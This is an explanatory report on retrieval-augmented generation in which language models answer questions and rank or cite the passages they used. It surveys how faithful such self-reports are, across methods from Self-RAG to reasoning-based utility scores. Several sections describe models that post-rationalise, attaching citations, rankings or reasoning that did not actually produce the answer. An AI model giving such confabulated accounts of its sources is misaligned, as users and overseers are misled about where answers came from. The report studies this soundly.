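# Language models that answer a question and rank the passages they used: methods, reliability and the case for the approach

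## What it means for a model to rank its own passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A search step first finds passages, which are pieces of text relevant to the question, and adds them to the model's prompt. The model, called the generator, then writes an answer. Some systems also ask the generator to rank the passages by how much they mattered. This stated ranking may or may not match what happened while the model was producing the answer.

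*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method's name and basic design. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. The retriever turned the question and every passage into vectors (long lists of numbers) and picked the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. The generator, a model with 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), wrote the answer. What a model can state from its parameters alone, without any passage, is its parametric knowledge. The trade-off in using retrieval has not changed much since. According to *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), retrieval helps models answer factual questions beyond their training data but requires more storage and computing.

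A model can still draw on its parametric knowledge when it is given passages. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero on these questions. Lewis and colleagues also saw their generator shift from relying on a passage to relying on parametric knowledge partway through a book title. As it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, a passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* carried a high weight at the word "Sun", but the weights evened out across the passages once the title had begun. The same kind of model without retrieval could also finish the title.

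They could see this because their generator read one passage at a time and the system then added up the results, weighting each passage by an explicit probability. Most prompts now hold all the passages at once, and the answer comes without these weights. Anyone who wants to know which passage mattered has to measure each passage's effect from outside the model or ask the model.

Suppose a town has a stone bridge and a footbridge, and somebody asks when the town bridge opened. The search returns three passages. Passage A, from a local history, dates the stone bridge to 1931 and the footbridge to 1968. Passage B, from a newspaper, gives the same two years. Passage C, a council notice, gives no years but says "the town bridge" means the stone one. The generator answers "1931" and ranks the passages A, B, C. Whether that ranking is right depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure.

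### Four things a ranking could mean

The most familiar criterion for ranking is relevance, or whether a passage is about the question. Search engineers already use language models to sort results this way. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) includes a prompt for ranking 100 numbered passages in descending order of relevance to the query. The model doesn't write an answer in this task, so its ranking cannot describe how it produced one. For the bridge question, A, B, C is a sensible order by relevance, because only A and B contain dates.

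A passage supports a finished answer if its text backs up what the answer states. A reader can check this by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of link corroborative and notes that the same supporting sources would still apply if a different model had produced the same output. (The paper's other category, contributive attribution, does depend on the model, but there it covers sources in the training data, not passages in a prompt.) In the bridge case, A and B each support "1931" only when combined with C.

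Utility is whether a passage improves the answer of a given model. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define it as a difference:

utility of passage d = accuracy of the answer with d − accuracy of the answer with no passage

A passage counts as useful when the result is above zero. This requires that the model lacks the knowledge, the passage supplies it, and the model can use it. Even a perfectly relevant passage has no utility for a model that could answer without it. Zhang and colleagues identified the useful passages for each of four models. Each model did best with its own set, and the passages that human annotators chose were often second best.

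*Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between relevance and usefulness to a 1971 paper by William Cooper, who had human searchers in mind. It adds that a passage can be redundant alongside some passages but supply the missing step alongside others. The formula above misses this because it tests each passage alone. Passage C, for example, contains no year, so it would score zero for any model that did not already know the two dates, even though A and C together answer the question.

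Influence is how much a particular answer depended on a passage. It can be measured by removing the passage, altering it or keeping it alone, and checking how much the output changes. Unlike utility, influence doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If a passage gives a wrong year and the generator copies it, the passage has had a large influence and done only harm. In the bridge prompt, B still supplies both dates if A is removed, but without C the generator has to guess which bridge the question is about. C may well be the most influential of the three, even though it ranks last by relevance. If the generator had already learned the year in training, perhaps none of the passages had much influence.

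A prompt that asks for passages "in order of importance" does not specify which of the four meanings is intended. A user who reads the list as an account of where the answer came from is treating it as a ranking by influence, which is the hardest kind to get right.

### Rankings and citations

Much of the evidence about how well models report their sources comes from citations, which are far more common than rankings. A citation ties a passage to a particular statement but doesn't rank it against other passages. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* (2024) gives a typical prompt, which asks the model to put the numbers of its sources at the end of the sentence, such as 1 alone or 1 and 3 together, and the order of the numbers has no meaning.

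A full ranking commits the model to more than a set of citations does. With five passages, citations amount to five yes-or-no judgments, while a ranking implies ten pairwise comparisons and picks one of 120 possible orders. A model can identify all the right passages and still put them in the wrong order. However, a ranking usually covers the answer as a whole, so it doesn't show which passage supports a particular sentence, as a citation does.

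Some set-ups ask a model to report which passages it used, but not to rank them. In *CUE-R* (2026), for example, a model answers from five passages and also returns the identifiers of the ones it selected, a confidence score and a brief rationale. Results from such experiments carry over to rankings only in part. A model is unlikely to rank passages correctly if it cannot name the ones it used, but being able to name them may not be enough.

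### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of a distinction used throughout this subject, between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on reasoning that didn't produce the prediction.

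Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness judged by degree, not as a yes-or-no verdict. This suits rankings, since a list may have the top passage right and the rest in no meaningful order.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful citation by three conditions. The cited document must be among those retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal impact on the statement. Most earlier evaluations stopped at the second condition. In the paper's example, a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it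 may have answered from parametric knowledge and then attached a document that happened to agree, which is called post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases, so reading it cannot show which one occurred. A stated ranking that does not reflect how the answer was produced is a confabulated (or hallucinated) ranking, and it can look as good as a faithful one.

Many papers on RAG call an *answer* faithful when the retrieved documents support it, as does the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022). This report calls that property support and uses "faithfulness" only for explanations.

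### Where self-explaining models came from

The idea of having a model justify its own output predates RAG. The early work is now dated, as it used small models that each handled one narrow task, but both the basic arrangements and the main worry about them come from it.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model in which one part picked out short fragments of the input and another made the prediction from those fragments, which served as the justification. This works for a film review, where a phrase such as "the acting was terrible" largely determines the prediction, but less well where the reason is not written in the input. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, therefore collected free-text reasons from human annotators for about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts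 it or does neither. Models could then learn to write reasons as well as labels.

Two years later, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, put both the answer and the explanation into a text format. They added the word "explain" before the input and trained one model to write the label, then the word "explanation", then the reason. A model that produces both an answer and its own explanation in this way is called self-rationalising. Narang and colleagues conceded that such a model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" (quoted in Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020, *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*). Wiegreffe and her co-authors tested whether labels and reasons were associated, for example whether noise in the input damaged both at similar levels. They found good agreement in the models they tried, but described this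 as a necessary condition for faithfulness, which leaves open whether the reasons were faithful.

This kind of training needed many human-written reasons. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) tried using only a handful of examples. Human raters scored the plausibility of the explanations at 51% for GPT-3, the best result, and 76% for explanations written by people. A current model can write a fluent rationale, along with an answer and a list of sources, from a few lines of instruction and without special training, but the question Narang and colleagues raised still applies to the result.

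### Ranking before or after the answer

A model that writes both outputs has to write one of them first. Let q be the question, D the set of passages, r the ranking and a the answer. P(r | q, D) stands for the probability that the model writes ranking r, given the question and the passages. The two orders are then:

Ranking first: P(r | q, D) × P(a | q, D, r)

Answer first: P(a | q, D) × P(r | q, D, a)

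*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the corresponding formulas for explanations in general, under the names explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. In probability theory, the two products must be equal because they are two ways of splitting up the same joint probability. With a language model they can differ, because the two prompts set up different processes. The model writes from left to right, so each word can depend only on the text before it.

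In the answer-first order the answer is complete before the first letter of the ranking exists. The ranking can describe how the answer arose, accurately or otherwise, but it cannot have contributed to it. It can also lean on the answer: having written "1931", the generator can look for passages containing "1931" and put those on top, whatever it did a moment earlier. (The request for a ranking is another matter. It usually sits in the prompt from the start, and it may affect the answer even though the ranking itself does not.)

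When the model ranks the passages first, the ranking is part of the text it answers from, so it can affect the answer. If the model puts C on top, C's statement about which bridge is meant may have more influence on the year it picks. The formula allows this effect but does not guarantee it. The model may answer exactly as it would have without a ranking, in which case P(a | q, D, r) equals P(a | q, D).

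In 2018, Camburu and colleagues tested models that gave a label and a reason, rather than a ranking, in both orders. The label-first model got 83.96% of labels right, and 34.68% of its reasons were correct when the label was correct. With the reason first, label accuracy fell to between 81.59% and 81.71%, while 49.8% of reasons were correct in one version and 64.27% in another. Order was not the only difference, because the label-first model had been selected for its labels alone and the better reason-first version had an extra component. "Correct" also meant that a human reader accepted the reason, which has more to do with plausibility than with faithfulness.

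The reason-first design was stricter than the formula above in that the part that chose the label received only the reason, not the original sentences, so the label had to depend on the reason. A ranking alone gives no such guarantee. The list "C, A, B" does not contain the answer, so the model has to go back to the passages, and it need not use them in the order it listed. The answer is forced to depend on the ranking only if the system acts on the ranking, for example by deleting the lowest-ranked passages before the model answers.

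Many prompts ask for more than a bare list. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) prompts the model to analyse each passage, gather the useful information into a short narrative, and then answer. The prompt also tells the model to answer from its own knowledge if none of the passages work, so even with this prompt the model can judge the passages carefully and then give an answer that doesn't use them.

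The distinction is even less clear for models that reason at length before they reply. Such a model may compare the passages and choose an answer in its reasoning, then print the answer above the ranking. The output looks answer-first, but the model judged the passages earlier, and that judgment may have shaped the answer. Determining which formula applies requires looking at everything the model generated, including the reasoning that many products hide from the user.

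## Methods that judge passages before or while answering

A retriever usually encodes the question and each passage as separate vectors and compares them, so its ranking is only a rough guide. RAG systems have often added a second model, smaller than the generator, to rerank the passages before they reach the generator. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using the generator for both reranking and answering.

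### Judging passages sentence by sentence

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to write its judgments into the answer as it goes. They added special tokens to its vocabulary, which the model writes in the same way as ordinary words. Working one sentence at a time, the model first writes a token for whether a search would help. If so, the retriever fetches passages and the model reads each one separately. For each passage it writes a relevance token (relevant or irrelevant), a candidate for the next sentence, a support token (fully, partially or not supported by the passage) and a usefulness rating from 1 to 5. The system then scores each candidate:

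score = P(sentence | prompt, passage, earlier sentences) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

The last three terms come from the probability the model assigns to the best verdict, such as "fully supported", relative to the other options. The system keeps the two best candidates at each step and returns the highest-scoring sequence.

This procedure ranks candidate sentences, and because each comes from one passage, it also ranks the passages. Each sentence is tied unusually closely to its passage because the model was given no other passage when generating it, though it could still use its parametric knowledge. However, a sentence can't easily combine two passages. In the bridge example, neither A nor C would be enough alone. The usefulness rating also differs from utility as defined earlier, because it rates the response without regard to the passage. Self-RAG generates both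 this rating and the support token after the candidate sentence, so it partly belongs with the methods that judge passages using a draft answer.

To train the model, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of token. They trained a second model, the critic, to imitate those labels, and used it to insert tokens into 150,000 examples of instructions and responses. The generator, a version of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, then learned to write text and tokens together. Its judgments therefore imitate how GPT-4 would read the question, the passage and the response, and the labels contain no information about which passage the generator relied on.

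On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the smaller version of Self-RAG got 54.9% right. A Llama 2 model tuned on the same examples with the tokens and passages removed got 48.7% when given retrieved passages at test time. On a test with long answers, 66.9% of Self-RAG's citations supported the statements they were attached to, against 5.0% for the tuned Llama 2, which had not been trained to cite. Giving the support token more weight improved the citations further but made the text less fluent.

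### Scoring, deleting, then answering

*RankRAG* (Yu, Ping and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to rank the passages and answer the question, in two separate steps. The retriever first fetches 100 passages, or 30 for the larger version of the model. The model reads each passage alongside the question and judges whether it is relevant. The passage's score is the probability that the model answers "True". The system keeps the few highest-scoring passages, for example five, and the same model then answers the question from a new prompt that contains only those passages.

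Training started with 128,000 general examples of following instructions. A second stage mixed question answering with about 50,000 pairs of questions and passages labelled for relevance. In other examples, the model was given five passages and had to name all the relevant ones. A passage counted as relevant if it contained the answer, so passage C, which is needed to answer the bridge question, would count as irrelevant.

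Across nine test sets, the version with 8 billion parameters averaged 52.6 points, compared with 49.6 for ChatQA-1.5, a strong RAG model of the same size. When Yu and colleagues skipped the ranking step at answer time, their model's average fell to 49.8, so nearly all of its lead depended on that step. Ranking helped most on PopQA, where it raised the score from 49.3 to 57.6, and added less than one point on a fact-checking test. Ranking 20 to 100 passages added 0.9 to 6 times the original running time.

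Yu and colleagues also had ChatQA-1.5 rank the passages without training it to do so. On Natural Questions, recall in the top five passages dropped from 74.9% with the retriever's original order to 68.2% with ChatQA's. The model answered well from passages but was worse than the retriever at picking them out. Current models are far stronger, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that can use passages can also rank them.

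### Writing out the reasons

Unlike the previous two systems, the model in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* explains its choices, in a single pass that ends with the answer. It first states whether the retrieved passages are relevant to the question, and why. It then cites some of them, quotes key sentences and explains how each one helps. Finally, it writes a short analysis and the answer. The model judges relevance for the whole batch and does not order its citations by importance, so it selects passages and gives reasons but does not rank them.

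GPT-4 wrote 10,000 worked examples for training, and the researchers kept the 2,000 whose citations passed an automatic check and whose final answers were correct. They then tuned Llama 2 in three stages, at first hiding the later parts of each example so that the model gradually learned to write longer explanations. Filtering on correct answers removes bad examples, but it can't show whether a stated reason led to the answer or merely accompanies it.

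The version with 13 billion parameters scored 83.9% on FEVER, a fact-checking test, while Self-RAG at the same size scored 72.1%. Its leads on PopQA and Natural Questions were only 1.5 and 2.6 points. Without the relevance step, its FEVER score dropped to 72.2%. FEVER especially suits that step because "not enough info" is one of the possible verdicts, and the model gives it immediately if it finds no relevant passage.

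The scores of all three systems are mainly of historical interest, since they come from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that newer models have surpassed. Some later methods get a similar format from a prompt alone. The prompt in *Chain-of-Rank* (2025) asks for the numbers of the relevant passages and then the answer. With an untuned Llama 3 model, this worked about as well as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

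*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompted imitation of Self-RAG's tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using deliberately corrupted retrieved text. The imitation reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for ordinary RAG. A plain instruction to override the text when it conflicted with established facts helped more, raising accuracy to 73.5%. Prompting a model to imitate the tokens is not the same as training it to use them, so this comparison does not directly measure Self-RAG itself.

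Training has also moved from copying GPT-4's examples towards reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and is rewarded for good ones. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applies this to the analyse-then-answer format described earlier. In *EviNote-RAG* (2025), the model decides whether to search, takes notes on what it finds and answers once it has enough notes. Part of the reward measures whether the notes support the final answer, not whether they faithfully report what influenced it.

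### Rankers that serve another model

The alternative is to train a separate model to rank passages by what the generator needs. In *Bridging Relevance and Reasoning*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write out the reasoning needed to answer each question, re-sorted the documents by that reasoning, and tuned a ranker to match the new order.

Fan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Rank4Gen*, trained their ranker on the answers that generators produced. For each training question, they gave a generator the relevant documents in every possible order, sometimes with a few irrelevant ones mixed in. Another language model judged the answers to determine which arrangements worked better. The ranker first learned to pick relevant documents, then learned from pairs of better and worse arrangements for seven generators. Given the question, the candidate documents and a description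 of the generator, it outputs an ordered subset of the documents.

Fan and colleagues found that both the choice of documents and their order affected answer quality, and that an arrangement that worked well for one generator could work poorly for another. The self-reasoning paper, by contrast, reported that shuffling the retrieved documents made little difference. Both findings can be true because a random shuffle may help on some questions and hurt on others, leaving the average almost unchanged.

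Tailoring the ranking to the generator brought modest gains. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, Rank4Gen's answers exactly matched the reference answer 29.8% of the time, averaged over five test sets. A simpler ranker that selected a set of documents and was trained on the same questions reached 28.9%, while scoring each document separately gave 23.8%. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, Rank4Gen and the simpler set selector both scored 31.9%. Describing the generator to the ranker also helped only slightly with DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not used in training. Exact matches rose from 52.5% to 53.7% on one test and from 7.6% to 8.0% on another.

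A separate ranker has no access to the generator's workings, so its list cannot be the generator's self-report. It may still assess utility better, because Rank4Gen learned from what generators did with the documents, while Self-RAG and RankRAG learned mostly from labels of relevance and support.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) trains the ranker and the generator together under a shared reward, partly to make the generator less sensitive to the exact ranking it receives. If this works, answers become more stable, but the exact order of the passages is less closely related to what the generator writes.

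### Choosing a set instead of an order

*Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) selects an unordered set of passages instead of ranking them. Its selector, SETR, reads the question and 20 retrieved passages, lists the information the answer requires, finds passages that supply each piece, and outputs a set of any size. For the bridge question, the requirements are which bridge is "the town bridge" and when it opened. A and C together meet both, and B can be left out because it only repeats A. A ranking by relevance would put B second and might cut C.

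SETR is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on GPT-4o's selections for 40,000 questions. Lee and colleagues tested it on questions that require combining several passages, and used an untuned copy of the same base model to write the answers. On HotpotQA, 36.6% of the answers exactly matched the reference when SETR chose the passages, an average of 2.9 per prompt. With the top five passages from GPT-4o's ranking, 33.9% did. GPT-4o scored higher on a standard measure of how high the first relevant passage appears in a list (0.64 against 0.57, on another set of questions), so a better ranking by that measure did not mean better answers.

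Listing the requirements helped less than choosing a set. A version of SETR that selected passages without writing out any reasoning scored 36.7% on HotpotQA and came within about one point of the full version on the other three tests. SETR did less well in the Rank4Gen experiments, where Fan and colleagues retrained it with a different teacher model and tested it on other questions. It did worse than separate scoring for three of the four generators they reported in detail. The simpler set selector beat separate scoring for all four, so the evidence for choosing sets is stronger than the evidence for SETR's particular method.

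### A forecast of usefulness

A model that ranks passages before answering is predicting which ones will help. The accuracy gains above suggest that these predictions are often useful, but the answer may not rely on the passages ranked highest.

Deleting passages, as RankRAG does, prevents them from influencing the final answer, but the scores of the remaining passages need not match their influence. Five remaining passages may have scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88, and the answer may depend entirely on the fifth. A user who sees those scores next to the answer could easily mistake them for measures of how much each passage contributed.

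### Editing the ranking

One way to find out whether an answer depends on a ranking written before it is to change the ranking and generate the answer again. The experimenter records the ranking r that the model wrote, replaces it with an altered version r*, and has the model continue from there. The question and the passages stay the same, including the positions of the passages in the prompt, since moving them could change the answer by itself. The quantity of interest is the difference between two distributions of answers:

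P(a | q, D, r) compared with P(a | q, D, r*)

One pair of answers isn't enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently by chance. The experimenter needs many samples from each version, and questions on which the passages disagree. The bridge prompt would be a poor test, since any sensible ordering of A, B and C leads to 1931. If a fourth passage dated the stone bridge to 1934, moving it from the bottom of the ranking to the top might change the answer.

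If the answers don't change over many such edits, the ranking probably doesn't affect them, though it could still happen to match the passages' real influence. If the answers do change, they depend on the ranking, but the original order may still be wrong. Checking the order requires measuring each passage's influence separately.

The closest experiments edit or add other kinds of text that a model writes before its answer, so they are only indirect evidence about rankings. The ablations of RankRAG and the self-reasoning framework removed a whole step and compared average scores, which doesn't show whether a different judgment would have led to a different answer. Another self-reasoning experiment pasted the model's written reasoning into the prompts of other models. Llama 2's FEVER score rose from 53.4% to 79.2%, which shows that such text can influence an answer. But the pasted reasoning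 included an analysis, which can state the answer outright, and Llama 2 hadn't written it.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on four tasks, including fact-checking. In that task, the model answers a list of yes-or-no sub-questions about a claim, then gives a verdict that should follow from its answers. The researchers flipped sub-answers and asked for the verdict again. On average, the original verdict matched the model's own sub-answers in about 72% of cases, but the verdicts matched both before and after the edit in only about 49%, and in 10% for the largest model. The models could judge most of these claims without any list (82% correct on average), so they could reach a verdict without using the sub-answers.

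Telling two models to treat the edited list as the ultimate truth helped one on this task and made the other worse. The gap shrank to three points or less when the model passed its list to a small program that computed the verdict. In RankRAG's deletion step, too, software rather than the model acts on the judgment. All twelve models tested were open and worked without extended reasoning, so newer reasoning models may follow edits more closely. A ranking also constrains the answer less than a list of sub-answers, which determines a single correct verdict, so it is harder to say what a model that followed an edited ranking should have written.

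Chen and colleagues ran a similar test within RAG. Their prompt makes the model write down what the retrieved text implies, what it would have answered itself, where the two conflict and how it resolves the conflict. They then inserted mistakes into this trace, or cut it short, and measured the relative drop in accuracy. The prompt improved accuracy on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on three Claude models by 2.2 to 4.6 points. Only Gemini's answers were highly sensitive to changes in the trace. The Claude models' answers depended much less on what the trace contained, even though they were more accurate with the prompt.

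*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared models' answers with and without written reasoning, on yes-or-no questions with supporting documents. The reasoning shifted answer probabilities by only about half a percent, and the paper concludes that the reasoning mainly justified answers after the fact. The comparison didn't test edited reasoning, so sufficiently misleading reasoning might still have changed the answers.

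## Methods that rank passages after an answer exists

A model can also judge its passages once an answer exists. In some methods the answer is a draft, which the model uses to choose or rank the passages. It then answers again from the passages it kept, to improve the answer. In other methods the answer is final, and the model or a program gives each passage credit afterwards to describe how the answer came about. This is closer to what a user expects from a stated ranking.

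### Why a draft answer helps

A model that judges a passage without a draft answer has to work out both what the question requires and whether the passage supplies it. With a draft, the model can look for passages that lead to that answer. But it can then undervalue a useful passage that doesn't state the answer, such as passage C in the bridge example, which gives no year when the draft says "1931". And if the draft is wrong, the model may look for passages that agree with the mistake.

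*Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) compared several prompts for judging whether passages are useful. For each question from Natural Questions, the model received ten passages in random order. One contained the correct answer, and about three were copies of it with a wrong name, date or number swapped in. The rest were closely or loosely related to the question but didn't answer it. Depending on the prompt, the model judged each passage alone as useful or not, picked the better passage from each of the 45 possible pairs, selected the useful passages from the full list, or ranked the full list.

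The results come mainly from GPT-3.5 and are now dated. When GPT-3.5 judged one passage at a time, it accepted too many. It accepted 93% of the correct passages, but only 22% of the passages it accepted were correct. When it chose from the full list, it found 73% of the correct passages, and 57% of its choices were correct. With a prompt that asked for relevant passages instead of useful ones, it still found 74% of the correct passages, but only 37% of its choices were correct. It also put the correct passage first more often when ranking by usefulness (58% of questions) than by relevance (39%).

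This advantage disappeared on a second dataset, MSMARCO-QA, where the top passage was correct about 40% of the time with either prompt. The false passages in that dataset were fluent text written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the swapped names in the first dataset made its false passages incoherent and easier to reject. GPT-3.5 may therefore have ranked some of those passages lower because it detected clumsy edits, rather than because it judged their usefulness.

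When GPT-3.5 answered the question before judging the passages, its yes-or-no verdicts and its choices from the full list improved, but its judgments of pairs did not. Asking for brief reasoning instead of an answer reduced the score for selecting a set by 11.8%. The benefit therefore seems to come from having an answer to compare the passages with, not just from writing more text before judging.

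Better judgments improved the final answers only slightly. With the top ten retrieved passages, GPT-3.5 exactly matched the reference answer on 46.5% of the Natural Questions. First ranking the passages by usefulness raised this to 48.6%. Because the judgments depended on the order of the passages, the researchers also had the model judge ten shuffled lists and combined the results by vote, which raised the score to 49.5%. Given the passage that human annotators had marked as correct, the model scored 66.4%.

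### Judging and answering in a loop

A draft written from all ten passages can pick up errors from the bad ones. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs*, let the draft and the judgments correct each other over several rounds. Their method, ITEM, takes its idea from the philosopher Alfred Schutz, who held that different kinds of relevance influence one another. In round t, the model does two things:

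draft aₜ = answer to q using the selected passages Uₜ₋₁

selection Uₜ = passages in D that are useful for producing aₜ

The first draft uses the full set D. The model judges the full set again in every round, so a passage it dropped earlier can return. In a longer version, the model also re-ranks the passages by relevance after each draft and before each selection. The loop stops when the selection no longer changes, or after three rounds.

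The table shows F1 scores on the ten-passage test described above, with the model choosing from the full list. F1 combines the share of correct passages that the model found with the share of its choices that were correct.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment without a draft | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| Draft and judgment in one reply | 66.1 | 47.3 |
| ITEM, one round | 72.4 | 50.5 |
| ITEM with relevance ranking, one round | 74.4 | 55.7 |
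| ITEM with relevance ranking, up to three rounds | 76.3 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first round, and repeating the loop adds at most two points. Writing the draft in a separate call helps more than writing it in the same reply as the judgment.

Qwen3-8B also reached 56.0 without a requested draft when its extended reasoning was switched on, but it took 31 seconds per question, compared with 7 seconds for three rounds of ITEM. A model that reasons at length can draft an answer for itself, which may be why it needs the loop less. A draft also adds little to the rankings of some newer models. In Zhang and colleagues' work on model-specific utility, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a 100-point ranking measure from 58.9 to 60.4.

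Instead of drafting an answer, ITEM can draft a list of the information needed to answer the question. For the bridge question, the list might include "which bridge is meant", which would give the model a reason to keep passage C. On the ten-passage test, GPT-3.5 did better with ordinary drafts, while Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the lists after one round. But each question in that test had only one correct passage, so the test couldn't measure whether the lists help when an answer depends on several passages.

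The loop can correct some errors. In one example, Mistral-7B wrote a roughly correct draft that included an irrelevant detail, and then accepted a useless passage. The next draft left out the detail, and the model dropped the passage. But a selection that stops changing can still be wrong. Suppose the first draft for the bridge question is "1968", the year the footbridge opened. Passages A and B both contain that year, so the model may keep them, drop C, and write the next draft without the one passage that could have corrected the mistake. One of ITEM's prompts warns the model that the reference answer may be wrong.

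Final answers again improved less than the selections. GPT-3.5 matched 46.5% of the reference answers when it used all ten retrieved passages and 49.7% after three rounds. Llama 3 8B went from 51.0% to 50.3%, so the selection didn't help it on this measure.

These judgments are mostly about whether a passage supports an answer, not whether it influenced one. The model writes its final answer after the selection, so the selection shows which passages the model had available in that last step, but not which of them it used.

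### Asking the model about its own answer

A more direct approach is to ask the model why it gave an answer. Garigliotti (2024) made an early attempt in *Explaining LLM-based Question Answering via the self-interpretations of a model*, using GPT-3.5 and 60 questions whose answers were lists of names. One prompt was "Why do you think that this is the answer to the question?" In another, Garigliotti asked what the model would have answered if the passages had been in a different order.

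Garigliotti measured how many correct answers the model found and how good its citations were, but not whether its explanations were true. With three passages in random order and two worked examples, the model found 54% of the correct answers with the ordinary prompt, 61% with the extra "why" question and 62% with the extra question about order. Without worked examples, and with the passages in their retrieved order, the share was slightly lower with either question. The test had 60 questions, so differences of this size are weak evidence either way.

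The question about order was a good choice because its answer can be checked. Garigliotti ran the same questions with the passages in other orders and so could have compared the model's predictions with its actual answers, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

### Scoring passages from the model's reasoning

*Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) turns such reports into numbers. Its method, Trace Utility Gain (TUG), scores each passage after the model has reasoned over all of them and answered. TUG is meant to judge the quality of a set of retrieved passages without checking the answer against a reference answer.

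TUG is a response to methods that test passages separately. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, UDCG, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability that it answers instead of abstaining. This probability raises the passage's score if the passage contains the answer and lowers it if not. The penalty matters because passages can mislead a model. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 89% of questions correctly when given one relevant passage and four weakly distracting ones, but 82% when the four were strongly distracting. But because UDCG tests each passage alone, it would give passage C no credit, like the utility formula given earlier.

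TUG gives the model the whole numbered list of passages. The model reasons step by step, citing passages as it goes, and then either answers or writes that it has no response. Saleminezhad and colleagues tried four ways of turning this output into a score for each passage.

**Citations.** TUG-Cite gives a passage credit if the reasoning cites it:

Uᵢ = g × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the model cites passage i and 0 otherwise. The gate g reduces or removes the credit when the model abstains, because a model may cite passages while explaining that they don't answer the question. The paper describes g in words but gives no formula. It also states that TUG-Cite takes the model's confidence in its answer into account.

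**Roles.** For TUG-Role, the model also labels every passage after answering. "Support" means that the answer depends on the passage, "background" that the passage is related but not required, and "irrelevant" that it contributes nothing useful. A program then splits the reasoning into steps and separates citations that supply evidence from those that reject a passage:

Uᵢ = η × max(0, λCᵢ⁺ − βCᵢ⁻)

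Cᵢ⁻ counts the steps that reject the passage. Cᵢ⁺ adds up the steps that use it, weighting each step from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with the final answer. The constants λ and β set the balance between the two. The gate η removes credit when the model abstains and reduces it when few of the answer's words appear in the cited passages.

Counting shared words is a crude way to trace reasoning. Suppose the model cites passage C in the step "the town bridge is the stone bridge". If it then answers "1931", the step and the answer share no words, so C may get no credit. If it answers "The stone bridge opened in 1931", C gets some credit, although its part in the reasoning is the same.

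**Similarity.** TUG-Sem needs no citations. It converts the reasoning T and each passage dᵢ into vectors, using a function e, and compares them:

τᵢ = (cos(e(T), e(dᵢ)) + 1) / 2

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the rest of the formula rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

**Self-assessment.** TUG-Self prompts the model a second time with the question, the passages, its reasoning and its answer, and has it rate from 0 to 1 how much it relied on each passage. Sorting these ratings would give a stated ranking, so this version is the closest to the subject of this report. However, in the second call the model reads its earlier reasoning as text, much as an outside reader would.

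Finally, TUG combines the passage scores into one score for the whole set of k passages:

S = (1/k) × Σ wᵢτᵢ

The weight wᵢ depends on the passage's role in the reasoning, with a mild penalty for passages that the model identifies as unhelpful.

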